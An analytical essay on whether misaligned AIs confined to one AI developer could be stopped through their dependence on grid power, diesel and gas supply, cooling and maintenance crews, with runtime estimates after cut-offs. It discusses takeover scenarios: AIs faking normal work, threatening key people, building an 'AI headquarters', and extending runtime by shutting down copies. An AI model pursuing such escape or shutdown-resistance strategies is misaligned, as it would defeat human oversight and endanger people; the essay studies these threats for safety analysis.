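# Physical dependence of AI inside one developer on electricity, chips and data-center operations

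## The argument that AI inside one company can be cut off

AI systems run on physical machines that depend on people for almost everything, including electricity, cooling, spare parts, new chips and labor. Some people therefore doubt that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could seize power from humanity. This argument is strongest when all the AIs run inside one company, because others own the power plants, the chip factories and often the computers.

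A data center is a building or campus of networked computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them working. An accelerator is a chip for AI calculations, and the best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The grid is the network of power plants, lines and substations that supplies electricity to homes, factories and data centers. A fab is a factory that makes computer chips.

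In this scenario, one developer trains a powerful model and runs a very large number of copies of it on the company's own work, such as writing code and designing the next model. The scenario assumes that these copies, a lab-bound AI population, are misaligned and act together, which goes well beyond present evidence. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, though Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

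The large internal AI workforce is less hypothetical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees.

### How many copies one company could run

The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2022 argued on the blog Cold Takes that AI could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. Numbers would be enough. Karnofsky imagined a system arriving around 2036 that could do roughly whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and took cost figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a yardstick for computing needs. Training the system would take about 10³⁰ calculations. Running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the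 amount of work that the training hardware could do afterwards:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of one copy's time.

If training the model took a year, the same hardware could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky wrote that this was over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number could grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies per chip.

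Training runs today are much smaller than that. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is at least ten thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. With the same amount of computation per copy, 10²⁶ calculations would run only about 30,000 copies for a year.

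However, a developer has far more hardware than one training run uses, so it makes sense to estimate the number of AI workers from the hardware instead. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, then converted these into days of human work. A conversion based on human thinking speed gives about 80 million workers, while one based on the tokens a model actually spent on software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could then perform. Dividing the same hardware's capacity by a common estimate of the brain's computing power gives only 100,000.

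The count is uncertain by a factor of a thousand or so, and it is changing. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people working around the clock.

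The exact number of AIs doesn't matter much to the question of dependence. Even 400,000 would far outnumber the staff of any AI developer, but they would have no hands to do physical work, and that would still be true of 300 million.

### Unplugging the servers

Karnofsky raised the objection that these AIs would be "virtual" and humans could unplug the servers. He granted that this would make things harder for the AIs but was not very reassured, because he expected a large population of them to find some way to protect itself from shutdown. The AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property under their own control where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might rent the property in their own names. The AIs might fake normal work while using the company's servers for themselves, or threaten people in key positions.

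That confidence, though, came partly from Karnofsky's main scenario, in which AIs are spread throughout the economy, perhaps already operate robots and weapons, and coordinate across the world. AIs inside one lab start with none of these advantages. They work for a single company, which often rents its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

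With the AIs confined in this way, the case against them becomes what can be called the dependence argument. It has five premises.

1. The AIs run on accelerators in data centers, and they stop when those accelerators lose power, overheat or wear out.
2. People whom the AIs do not control provide the power, the cooling, the repairs and the replacement chips.
3. The AIs could not secure substitutes before the existing supplies ran out.
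4. In a conflict, the outsiders would notice and stop the supplies, or the conflict itself would leave nobody to provide them.
5. No threat or bargain would keep the outsiders from acting.

Therefore a lab-bound AI population could not win a conflict with humanity.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to plain fact in late 2026. OpenAI's computing fleet alone had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of roughly 1.5 million average American homes, and a fleet that size needs many people to keep it running. In a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agreed. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, makes clear that nobody has yet mapped the whole supply chain and counted the people in it.

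Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous stock of accelerators, so the person able to switch off DeepMind's computers may be a colleague rather than an outsider. But other companies still fabricate its chips. Outsiders would also keep plenty of computing power of their own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

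The dispute is over the other three premises. Karnofsky's headquarters scenario contradicts premise 3. The faked work is an objection to premise 4, and the threats are an objection to premise 5.

### Killing everyone as suicide

One version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to switch the AI off. Jeffrey Heninger made it in a post for the research group AI Impacts, responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict. Humans run the power plants, and they make and fit the parts that break. GPUs last perhaps five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, much of which depends on skills that engineers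 carry in their heads. Heninger wrote that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI), because it would kill the people who keep the AI running.

Heninger thought the AI could learn the necessary skills first, but would have to either practice them or risk its future on untested skills. Heninger also thought people would detect a secret chip industry much more easily than a secret intention.

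The argument also assumes that the AI cares about surviving. Heninger conceded this, and added that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. I see no gap in that reasoning, but it doesn't rule out murder-suicide, as Heninger acknowledged.

One reader of the post's copy on LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, objected on different grounds, arguing that anything able to kill everybody in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence beforehand. That may hold for a very capable planner, but an AI could have one ability without the other, since spreading a disease does not require knowing how to run a chip factory. Another reader described how this might happen. An AI seizes computing power and does terrible damage, then later needs maintenance and finds nobody left to do it.

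A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a related conclusion in 2025 by asking what an AI would need in order to cause extinction. The team studied nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things, and that without all four the attempt would fail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives the list as it stands in the report:

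- the objective of causing human extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive humans into helping, and to avoid detection.

The requirement about maintainers exists because killing everyone is hard. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places. To kill the survivors, the AI would have to keep running through the collapse while its power stations were losing their staff. Heninger doubts that a far-sighted AI would want to kill everyone, whereas RAND argues that an AI that did want to might not last long enough to finish.

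Critics of the RAND study say it gets the order of events wrong. Those who take power by force seldom kill all their new subjects. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, soon surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could keep the maintainers working and, if it wanted extinction at all, wait until it had replaced them. This is a good reply to RAND's third requirement, because the AI would have to meet it before causing extinction but not before taking power. However, the reply leaves open how AIs in rented data centers would gain control of anyone.

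### Ruling without replacing people

Extinction and takeover therefore need separate treatment. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone that helps to distinguish them, which is a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, along with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, and argues that AIs would have to reach this point before killing everyone, or they would not survive either.

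Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take over the world, and securely keep control of it, while still depending on people for essential physical work. Slaveholders and occupying armies have depended on the labor of people they controlled. The dependence of AIs inside one developer on human workers therefore protects humanity only as long as those workers are free to refuse.

It also matters what happens to the AIs when a supply fails, and there are three quite different possibilities.

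Deliberate shutdown is the fastest way to cut off the AIs. Somebody turns off the power or disables the machines, and the AIs running there stop. This requires people who know that something is wrong, have access and are willing to act, so it depends on premises 4 and 5.

Slow decay requires no decision. Fans, pumps and accelerators fail, nobody replaces them, and the number of running copies shrinks. Heninger's argument relies on this process, which would work even if no humans were left alive. But it may take years, and the AIs can act during that time.

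In the mildest failure, the AIs keep what they have but cannot add to it. Cotra distinguishes upkeep, which means repairing and eventually replacing equipment, from expansion, which means mining quartz, making wafers, etching chips and building new power sources. For a time, the AIs could get around the limit by improving their software so that more copies fit on the same hardware. A population of AIs stuck at its present size might still be dangerous, and its ability to extend its power over the world would depend on what it could get people to do.

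### Two times to compare

The argument is easier to test if one estimates two durations for each supply. The running time after cut-off is how long the AIs would keep operating once the supply stops. The time to replace is how long they would need to secure that supply without the people who now provide it.

Suppose the AIs start work on a replacement for their outside supply on day zero and need a time *T* to finish. Outsiders cut the supply at time *C*, and the AIs can run for a further time *R*. The AIs finish in time if *C* + *R* is at least *T*, so outsiders must cut the supply before *T* − *R* to stop them.

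The time outsiders have to cut off a supply can vary widely, as these hypothetical cases illustrate. If a replacement takes two years and stored supplies last two days, outsiders can wait almost two years and still stop the AIs. If a replacement takes eight years and the existing equipment lasts six, they have only the first two years to act. If the equipment would last longer than it takes to replace, even an immediate cut-off would not stop the AIs.

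Neither time is fixed. The AIs could lengthen *R* by switching off most of their copies to save fuel and spare parts, but they would then get less done. Help from people or robots would shorten *T*. Outsiders could also miss their chance to act by not noticing that the clock has started.

If the AIs killed everyone, all their supplies would stop on the same day. They would not have to be fully self-sufficient by then, but they would have to start producing each supply themselves before their stock of it ran out. One of Heninger's readers suggested that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and extend it. The AIs are at a greater disadvantage while people are alive and free to act, because they have to replace every essential supply that people could withhold, and losing any one of them would be enough to stop them.

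## Electricity from the grid, on-site plants and backup fuel

Losing electricity would stop the AIs sooner than losing any other supply. An accelerator stores almost no energy, so it stops calculating within a fraction of a second of losing power. How long the AIs could keep running after a cut-off therefore depends on the equipment between the accelerators and the point where the power is cut.

A data center on the grid gets electricity from distant power plants through high-voltage lines. A substation lowers the voltage, and its circuit breakers can isolate the site. Inside, the current passes through the building's switches to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over the moment the outside supply fails. The batteries need to last only until diesel generators start, which usually takes under a minute. The table gives rough figures for a conventional data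 center at full load, though designs vary a lot.

| Layer | Who can interrupt it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply through the substation | Grid operator, utility, power-plant owners | Indefinitely, while people run the grid |
| Batteries | Data-center staff | About 5 to 15 minutes |
| Generators on stored diesel | Data-center staff | About 12 to 48 hours |
| Generators with refueling | Data-center staff, fuel suppliers, anyone who can block the road | As long as deliveries continue and the engines hold up |
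| Cables from the switches to the racks | Data-center staff | No storage |

Data centers switch from the grid to their own generators automatically. On July 22, 2026, a routine disturbance on the transmission network led data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW to do so without warning in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history, and PJM (2026) reported effects on voltage, frequency and power flows across the whole eastern grid. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites, so the transfer was equivalent to more than a third of that load. If a utility cut power to sites like these, the AIs would keep working on generator power for a day or two.

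Some of the newest AI sites have no backup power for their GPUs. Microsoft says that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generation or UPS for its GPUs because the local utility supply is dependable enough. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a field report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) see a clear trend toward less backup equipment in AI companies' designs. This makes commercial sense, since a training run can restart from its last saved state after an outage. It also means that the utility could shut down the GPUs at a site like Fairwater immediately by opening its breaker.

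### Who may disconnect a data center

Grid operators have always needed the ability to cut customers off. If demand exceeds supply for long, generators shut down to prevent damage, and the failure can spread. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) cites a national reliability standard that requires operators' emergency plans to provide for "load shedding", which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest.

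A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6*, covers most large customers, including large computing sites, that connect to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025. Before connecting one, the utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment for reducing the customer's load during "firm load shed", the last-resort blackouts that affect even customers with guaranteed service. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes this as a power to disconnect customers remotely, nicknamed the "kill switch".

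The nickname overstates the law, which lets the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect a site during a shortage of electricity but not because of what its computers are doing. At an earlier stage, once ERCOT has used up nearly all its market tools, it can have the utility order sites above 75 MW to run their backup generators or reduce their load, if those generators can carry at least half the site's demand. A data center with enough generators could obey the order and keep all its AIs running.

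In July 2026, Texas regulators applied the new law strictly to a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm, the second data center planned for the site. The developer, Crusoe, argued that forcing the whole site offline would be disproportionate, but the commission disagreed. According to Utility Dive, the second center must be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physical breaker if necessary. Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, concluded that such projects now essentially need enough backup to carry their full load off-grid for a meaningful period, though Talley called this an untested assumption. If Talley is right, a rule that lets outsiders disconnect AI sites also gives developers a reason to build equipment that would keep the AIs running after a disconnection.

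Federal rules were still changing at the end of 2026. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ruled on new kinds of service in PJM for customers that have their own generation and agree to limit what they take from the grid. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains that these customers must install equipment that enforces the limit, because FERC thought fines alone might not be enough. A customer that fails to follow instructions a second time loses the service. PJM had proposed to start offering these services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

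In October, FERC rejected most of a more sweeping PJM plan that would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to "get cut off first" when the grid was short of power (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might discriminate between customers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). By mid-November the grid operators had filed another round of proposals, some of them about flexible loads (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

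The federal government has used emergency powers to move data centers onto their own generators. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The department estimated that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation was available nationwide (Click2Houston, 2026). The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that the department issued or extended similar orders twelve times between May and October, for PJM, Duke Energy and the operator of the central US grid. Each lasted days and served to maintain power for other customers.

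All of these rules apply to power shortages and treat a data center as a large customer. Anyone who wanted to cut power to stop misaligned AIs would need different legal grounds, such as a court order or a government's security powers, or would have to open the breaker first and justify it later. The breaker works the same way in either case, but that doesn't mean anyone would order its use.

### Fueling a one-gigawatt site

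Backup generators would keep the AIs running through a disconnection from the grid, but a site that draws 1 GW around the clock would burn about 6.5 million liters of diesel a day. Such a site uses 24 million kWh a day. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kWh of heat, and a large generator turns roughly 37% of that, or 3.7 kWh, into electricity.

24,000,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 6.5 million liters of diesel a day.

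A large road tanker carries about 32,000 liters, so the site would need around 200 deliveries a day, or one every seven minutes, day and night. Storing 48 hours of fuel would require tanks that hold 13 million liters. Outsiders who had already cut the grid connection could stop deliveries by blocking the road, without having to find every fuel supplier.

The AIs could make the fuel last longer by switching most of themselves off. At a tenth of full power, a two-day stock lasts about 20 days, and at a hundredth it lasts about 200, provided that cooling and other overheads shrink in proportion. One percent of a gigawatt is 10 MW. If 7 million digital workers fit on the roughly 2 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 10 MW would support about 35,000 of them. That is enough to do a lot of planning or persuasion, so the AIs could remain a concern well after two days. But they would still be in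 a known building with the road blocked, and the method helps only if nobody goes in and turns off the generators.

### Power plants on the site

AI companies already have a commercial reason to stop relying on utilities for power. A grid connection can take years, and they lose revenue while they wait. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion and that those computers could earn up to $100 billion a year, so the plant could pay for itself in about 20 days. Developers have responded with on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power because it sits on the customer's side of the meter. Most of it burns natural gas.

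By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers with a combined capacity of over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The market-intelligence firm Cleanview counted 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction, so less than a fifth of the planned capacity had been built or was under construction.

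An earlier count by the energy consultancy BloombergNEF found about the same planned total but much less capacity in operation. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that 114 GW was planned worldwide and only 2 GW was operating. The two firms' methods probably differ, but operating capacity does seem to be growing fast.

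The rest still deserves to be taken seriously. SemiAnalysis counts binding equipment orders for AI sites rather than announcements, and by September it had found 75 GW of them, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. A project with binding orders can still be canceled, and SemiAnalysis expected on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of US computers by the end of the year. That figure is the computers' own demand, which is smaller than the capacity of the plants that serve them.

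The developers that the scenario is about are among the companies planning to use off-grid power. In September OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computers and more than 500 gas engines. Anthropic's main Texas campus is to have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation.

On-site power removes two kinds of outside control. First, developers can get permits for such plants and build them without the approval of utilities or grid operators (Fortune, 2026), so they skip the connection queue. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) reports that projects fully separate from the Texas grid generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may still have to register with the state. Second, a site with no grid connection has no breaker that a utility could open to cut its power.

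A data center with an on-site plant may still be connected to the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW data center might have a 1,200 MW plant and permission to import 250 MW. It could run as before if the utility opened the breaker, but if the plant failed, the grid could supply only a quarter of the load. Many developers plan to connect to the grid later and keep it as a backup, which raises reliability without giving the utility much leverage over the site.

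### What a gas plant still needs from outside

The gas comes through a pipeline that another company usually controls. One contract described by Holbrook and colleagues supplies 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At the same rate, a 1 GW site needs 200 million cubic feet a day. A typical gas plant stores little or no fuel on site, so if the pipeline company closes a valve, the engines have only the gas still under pressure in the pipe, which would probably last minutes or hours.

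A data center that replaces the grid and its diesel tanks with a single gas line may run for less time after its supplies are cut off than a conventional one. Designers can reduce the risk with a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that also burn diesel. Trucks can also deliver compressed gas, as they already do for sites whose pipelines are unfinished. All of these options cost money, and all except the stored fuel still depend on outside suppliers.

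The gas network needs electricity, for example to run some of the compressors that push gas through the pipes. An "off-grid" campus that runs on pipeline gas can therefore lose its fuel because of a blackout somewhere else. Both the Texas law and the federal emergency orders account for this dependence. Texas exempts designated critical gas facilities from its disconnection rule, and the federal orders exclude the backup generators of pipeline facilities.

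A company other than the AI developer often controls the power plant. Firms such as VoltaGrid own the generators and sell the electricity under long contracts, and at some sites the customer signs separate contracts for the building and the electricity. The operator's employees can then shut the plant down. At xAI, which built a power plant for its own use, the people who can shut it down work for the developer or its contractors.

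Engines wear out as well. The type at OpenAI's Texas campus can need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 running hours, or every 7.5 to 10 years at 8,000 hours a year. With more than 500 engines, the plant would average about one major overhaul a week. Caterpillar's schedule for its own engines adds a smaller overhaul after about two and a half years, and oil, filters and spark plugs need attention within months. Without service crews, the plant would decline gradually. The Texas campus has over 2.1 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers. Some of the difference has to power cooling and other equipment, but many engines could still fail before all the computers lost power.

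Replacements are slow to get. Turbine makers were sold out into the 2030s, although makers of smaller engines were expanding quickly. Skilled labor is scarce too. The United States has about 10,200 boilermakers, who install high-pressure parts in the most efficient gas plants, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the trade to shrink.

A large grid has so much heavy spinning machinery that sudden changes in demand barely affect it, whereas an isolated plant has to absorb them alone. At xAI's first Memphis site, the computers' demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which strained the turbine shafts, and the company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the demand. AIs that schedule their own calculations could perhaps steady the load through software, but they could not realign a damaged shaft that way.

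The time it takes to build such a plant depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. Developers completed four data centers with on-site power, totaling 2 GW, over 18 months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. xAI accounted for 1.5 GW of that, largely from bought or leased mobile turbines. Pipelines can take longer. A 13-mile line in Louisiana is due to enter service 19 months after its federal application. In New Mexico, the pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus, missed its contractual date of August 15, 2026 and still had no approved route. Local opposition and worries about reliability are also holding back large off-grid projects, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

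For the dependence argument, though, the start date of the work matters. AIs that secretly needed a power plant would have to hide a project of a year or more, unless their company was already building one openly for ordinary business reasons. Premise 3 of the argument, that the AIs could not secure substitutes in time, is therefore weaker for generators than it first looks, and stronger for the fuel they burn every day.

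### Nuclear, solar and orbital power

A nuclear reactor would not need daily fuel deliveries. Power reactors usually run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so a blockade of trucks or pipelines would take a long time to work. But a reactor needs several hundred trained staff, and its operators can shut it down within seconds. Most reactors that a data center could use soon are already connected to the grid and closely regulated. In Texas, Amazon and the power company Vistra have applied to put a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Under Senate Bill 6, regulators must require an existing plant in such a deal to return its previous output to the grid if ERCOT asks for it in an emergency.

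Solar panels with batteries are the power source least subject to outside control, because nobody can cut off sunlight. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

The obstacle to running a large site on solar power is the size of the plant it would need. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a 1 GW site would need at least 4 GW of them, on perhaps 100 square kilometers of land. Covering 16 hours without useful sun would take 16,000 MWh of batteries, about 250 times as much as the Nevada site has, and a cloudy week would require more. A small solar-powered base would be far easier to build. The large plant could run for years with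 little attention, though dust and failures in its batteries and electronics would slowly reduce its output. It would also be impossible to hide, and an attacker could cut its cables.

Several companies have proposed data centers in orbit, where sunlight is almost continuous and there is no utility, pipeline or road to block. The owners would still depend on rockets to launch and replace the satellites, and on radio links to receive their output. Outsiders could ground the rockets and shut down or jam the ground stations. The satellites might then keep computing for years, but with little effect on people on Earth.

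### If the other customers disappeared

One counterargument is that power would be plentiful after a catastrophe that killed most people, because the AIs would no longer compete with homes and factories for fuel. The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, and a 1 GW site needs only about 0.2% of that. The country's stocks of diesel and similar fuels are on the order of 100 million barrels, or 16 billion liters. That could run the same site for nearly seven years if the fuel stayed usable that long, but untreated diesel keeps for perhaps a year.

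The reply is right about the quantity of fuel but leaves out delivery. Two hundred tanker loads a day still have to reach the site, and the fuel is spread among thousands of tanks. Self-driving trucks could cover part of the journey, but something would have to connect the hoses, pump the fuel and clear the roads. Gas would be easier to deliver because it can flow to a site under pressure for a while. Without workers, though, the wells, processing plants and compressor stations would shut down one after another. A gas-powered campus might last longest near a productive gas field.

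The grid would not keep delivering electricity for long. Generation has to match demand from second to second, and a sudden loss of customers is as dangerous as a loss of power plants. When PJM lost 3.9 GW of demand in July 2026, the effect was felt across the eastern grid, and the disappearance of most customers would be a far larger loss. Automatic controls would slow some plants down and disconnect others, and each disconnection could unbalance the rest of the grid.

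People also do a lot of work that the automatic controls don't. When PJM expected its reserves to fall below 5,800 MW during a heat wave in May 2026, its staff recalled power plants and lines from maintenance, issued alerts and asked the federal government for emergency powers.

Nobody has ever left a large grid to run by itself, so any figure for how long it would last is a guess. Coal plants need a constant supply of coal from their fuel yards, and gas plants need pipeline pressure. Nuclear plants have plenty of fuel but shut down automatically after many kinds of disturbance. Most of a large grid would probably fail within hours or a few days. Some areas with hydroelectric dams might keep going for weeks or longer if they separated cleanly from the rest of the grid and their supply and demand stayed in balance.

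AIs that had taken over the control rooms could shut down surplus plants in an orderly way, keep the most dependable ones running and steer power toward their own data centers. They would no longer need human dispatchers, which weakens the argument that they depend on people, and their power might last for months instead of days. A site near a large dam would have the best chance of lasting that long, because water arrives without trucks or pipelines. Eventually, though, a tree would fall on a line or debris would block an intake, and the AIs would need someone to clear it.

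If the AI were in conflict with people who were still alive, the grid would still have other customers, fuel would have other buyers, and staff would still run the control rooms. A government short of electricity would already have the equipment to disconnect data centers and would be used to disconnecting them first.

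## Cooling, repairs and the people inside the data center

Nearly all the electricity that goes into an accelerator comes out as heat, so a site that draws 1 GW has to remove almost 1 GW of heat continuously. If the cooling fails, the AIs stop even if the power is still on. The cooling equipment has pumps, valves and fans that wear out, and the people who maintain it often work for a company other than the AI developer.

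### From the chip to the outside air

In the newest AI racks, liquid carries away most of the heat. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on top of each accelerator, and pumps push coolant through the channels. The warmed coolant flows to a heat exchanger, where it heats a separate loop of water without mixing with it. That water carries the heat outdoors, where fans may blow air over the pipes or a cooling tower may evaporate some of the water. On hot days, a large refrigeration machine called a chiller may cool the water instead.

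*A GPU-based Correlator X-engine Implemented on the CHIME Pathfinder* (2015) describes a small liquid-cooled system built to process signals from a radio telescope. A sealed loop of half water and half antifreeze carried heat from ten computers to a heat exchanger, and an outer loop released it into the open air. In laboratory tests, the GPUs ran only about 10 °C hotter than the incoming water.

The cluster described in *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) removes 75–80% of its heat by liquid and the rest with fans, so some components could overheat if the fans failed, even with the coolant flowing normally.

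The temperature of a chip depends on the coolant in a simple way. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses this relation:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat × thermal resistance.

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than the coolant a chip runs for each watt of heat it gives off. Suppose a chip gives off 1,000 watts, the resistance is 0.04 °C per watt and the coolant arrives at 27 °C. The chip then runs 1,000 × 0.04 = 40 °C hotter than the coolant, at 67 °C. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, so does the chip. Slower coolant flow also makes the chip hotter, because it raises the resistance.

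Data centers with cooling towers also depend on an outside water utility. Removing 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 35 million liters of water a day, more than five times the volume of diesel the same site would burn on backup power. Well-protected sites typically store enough water for at least 12 hours. Sites that cool their water with fans and outside air use very little water, though they need more electricity.

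### How long the chips last without cooling

The time available depends on whether the coolant stops moving or merely stops getting cold.

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats each rack as a single mass of metal and liquid that gains heat from its computing jobs and loses heat to the coolant and, much more slowly, to the air in the room. If a pump fails and no standby pump starts, almost all of the heat stays in the rack. If the 1,000-watt chip from the earlier example, its cold plate and the liquid trapped inside together need 500 joules to warm by 1 °C, they warm by 2 °C every second. A chip that starts at 67 °C would then reach a limit of 87 °C in 10 seconds.

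If the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, the water in the loop absorbs heat and delays overheating. With 10,000 liters of water per megawatt of computers, the temperature rises 1 °C about every 42 seconds, so the water is 10 °C too warm after about seven minutes. Operators can add tanks of cold water, but not enough to last long. Absorbing the heat of a 1 GW site for one hour with the same 10 °C rise would take 86 million liters, or about 34 Olympic swimming pools.

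These rough calculations use illustrative values, not measured failure times. They fit the warning in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) that even a brief interruption can force GPU systems to throttle or shut down. A throttling chip slows itself to give off less heat, and if that isn't enough, it switches off to avoid damage.

The AIs could extend this time by shutting most of themselves down, as they could with diesel. At a hundredth of full load, seven minutes becomes nearly 12 hours. A rack under a light enough load needs no moving coolant, because heat leaks into the room as fast as the chips produce it. If a 100 kW rack could lose 2 kW that way, one or two of its GPUs might run indefinitely in a cool room. A cooling failure would stop nearly all the AIs within minutes but could leave a few running until somebody opened a breaker.

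Most failures don't get that far, because data centers have spare pumps and chillers that start automatically. Serious failures tend to involve a mistake or a fault that disables several machines at once.

### The cooling failure that halted CME

On the night of November 27, 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading at CME Group, the world's largest exchange operator by market value. CME rented space there from CyrusOne. Carrier Management (2025) describes the site as one of CyrusOne's older properties, running on older systems.

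Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that on-site staff and contractors caused the outage by failing to follow CyrusOne's standard maintenance procedure for draining the cooling towers before cold weather, when the water in them can freeze. The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose. In TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*, CyrusOne described a chiller plant failure that affected multiple cooling units.

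There was plenty of warning. CyrusOne first notified clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time, according to a confidential analysis that Bloomberg saw and described in *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME sent its own clients a one-line email about "technical issues" more than 16 hours later, at 9:41 p.m. Eastern, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

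CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because it expected the trouble to be over soon, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal (2025). The markets were down for more than 10 hours, which disrupted trading in gold, oil and other assets from Tokyo to London. CyrusOne later added backup cooling capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*.

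An AI developer that rents its data centers is in much the same position as CME was. Even when the developer's software works perfectly, the landlord's staff control the cooling, and the developer may have to rely on what the landlord tells it. AIs that could read the building's sensors directly would probably have reacted sooner than CME did, but they still could not have drained the towers.

### What usually goes wrong

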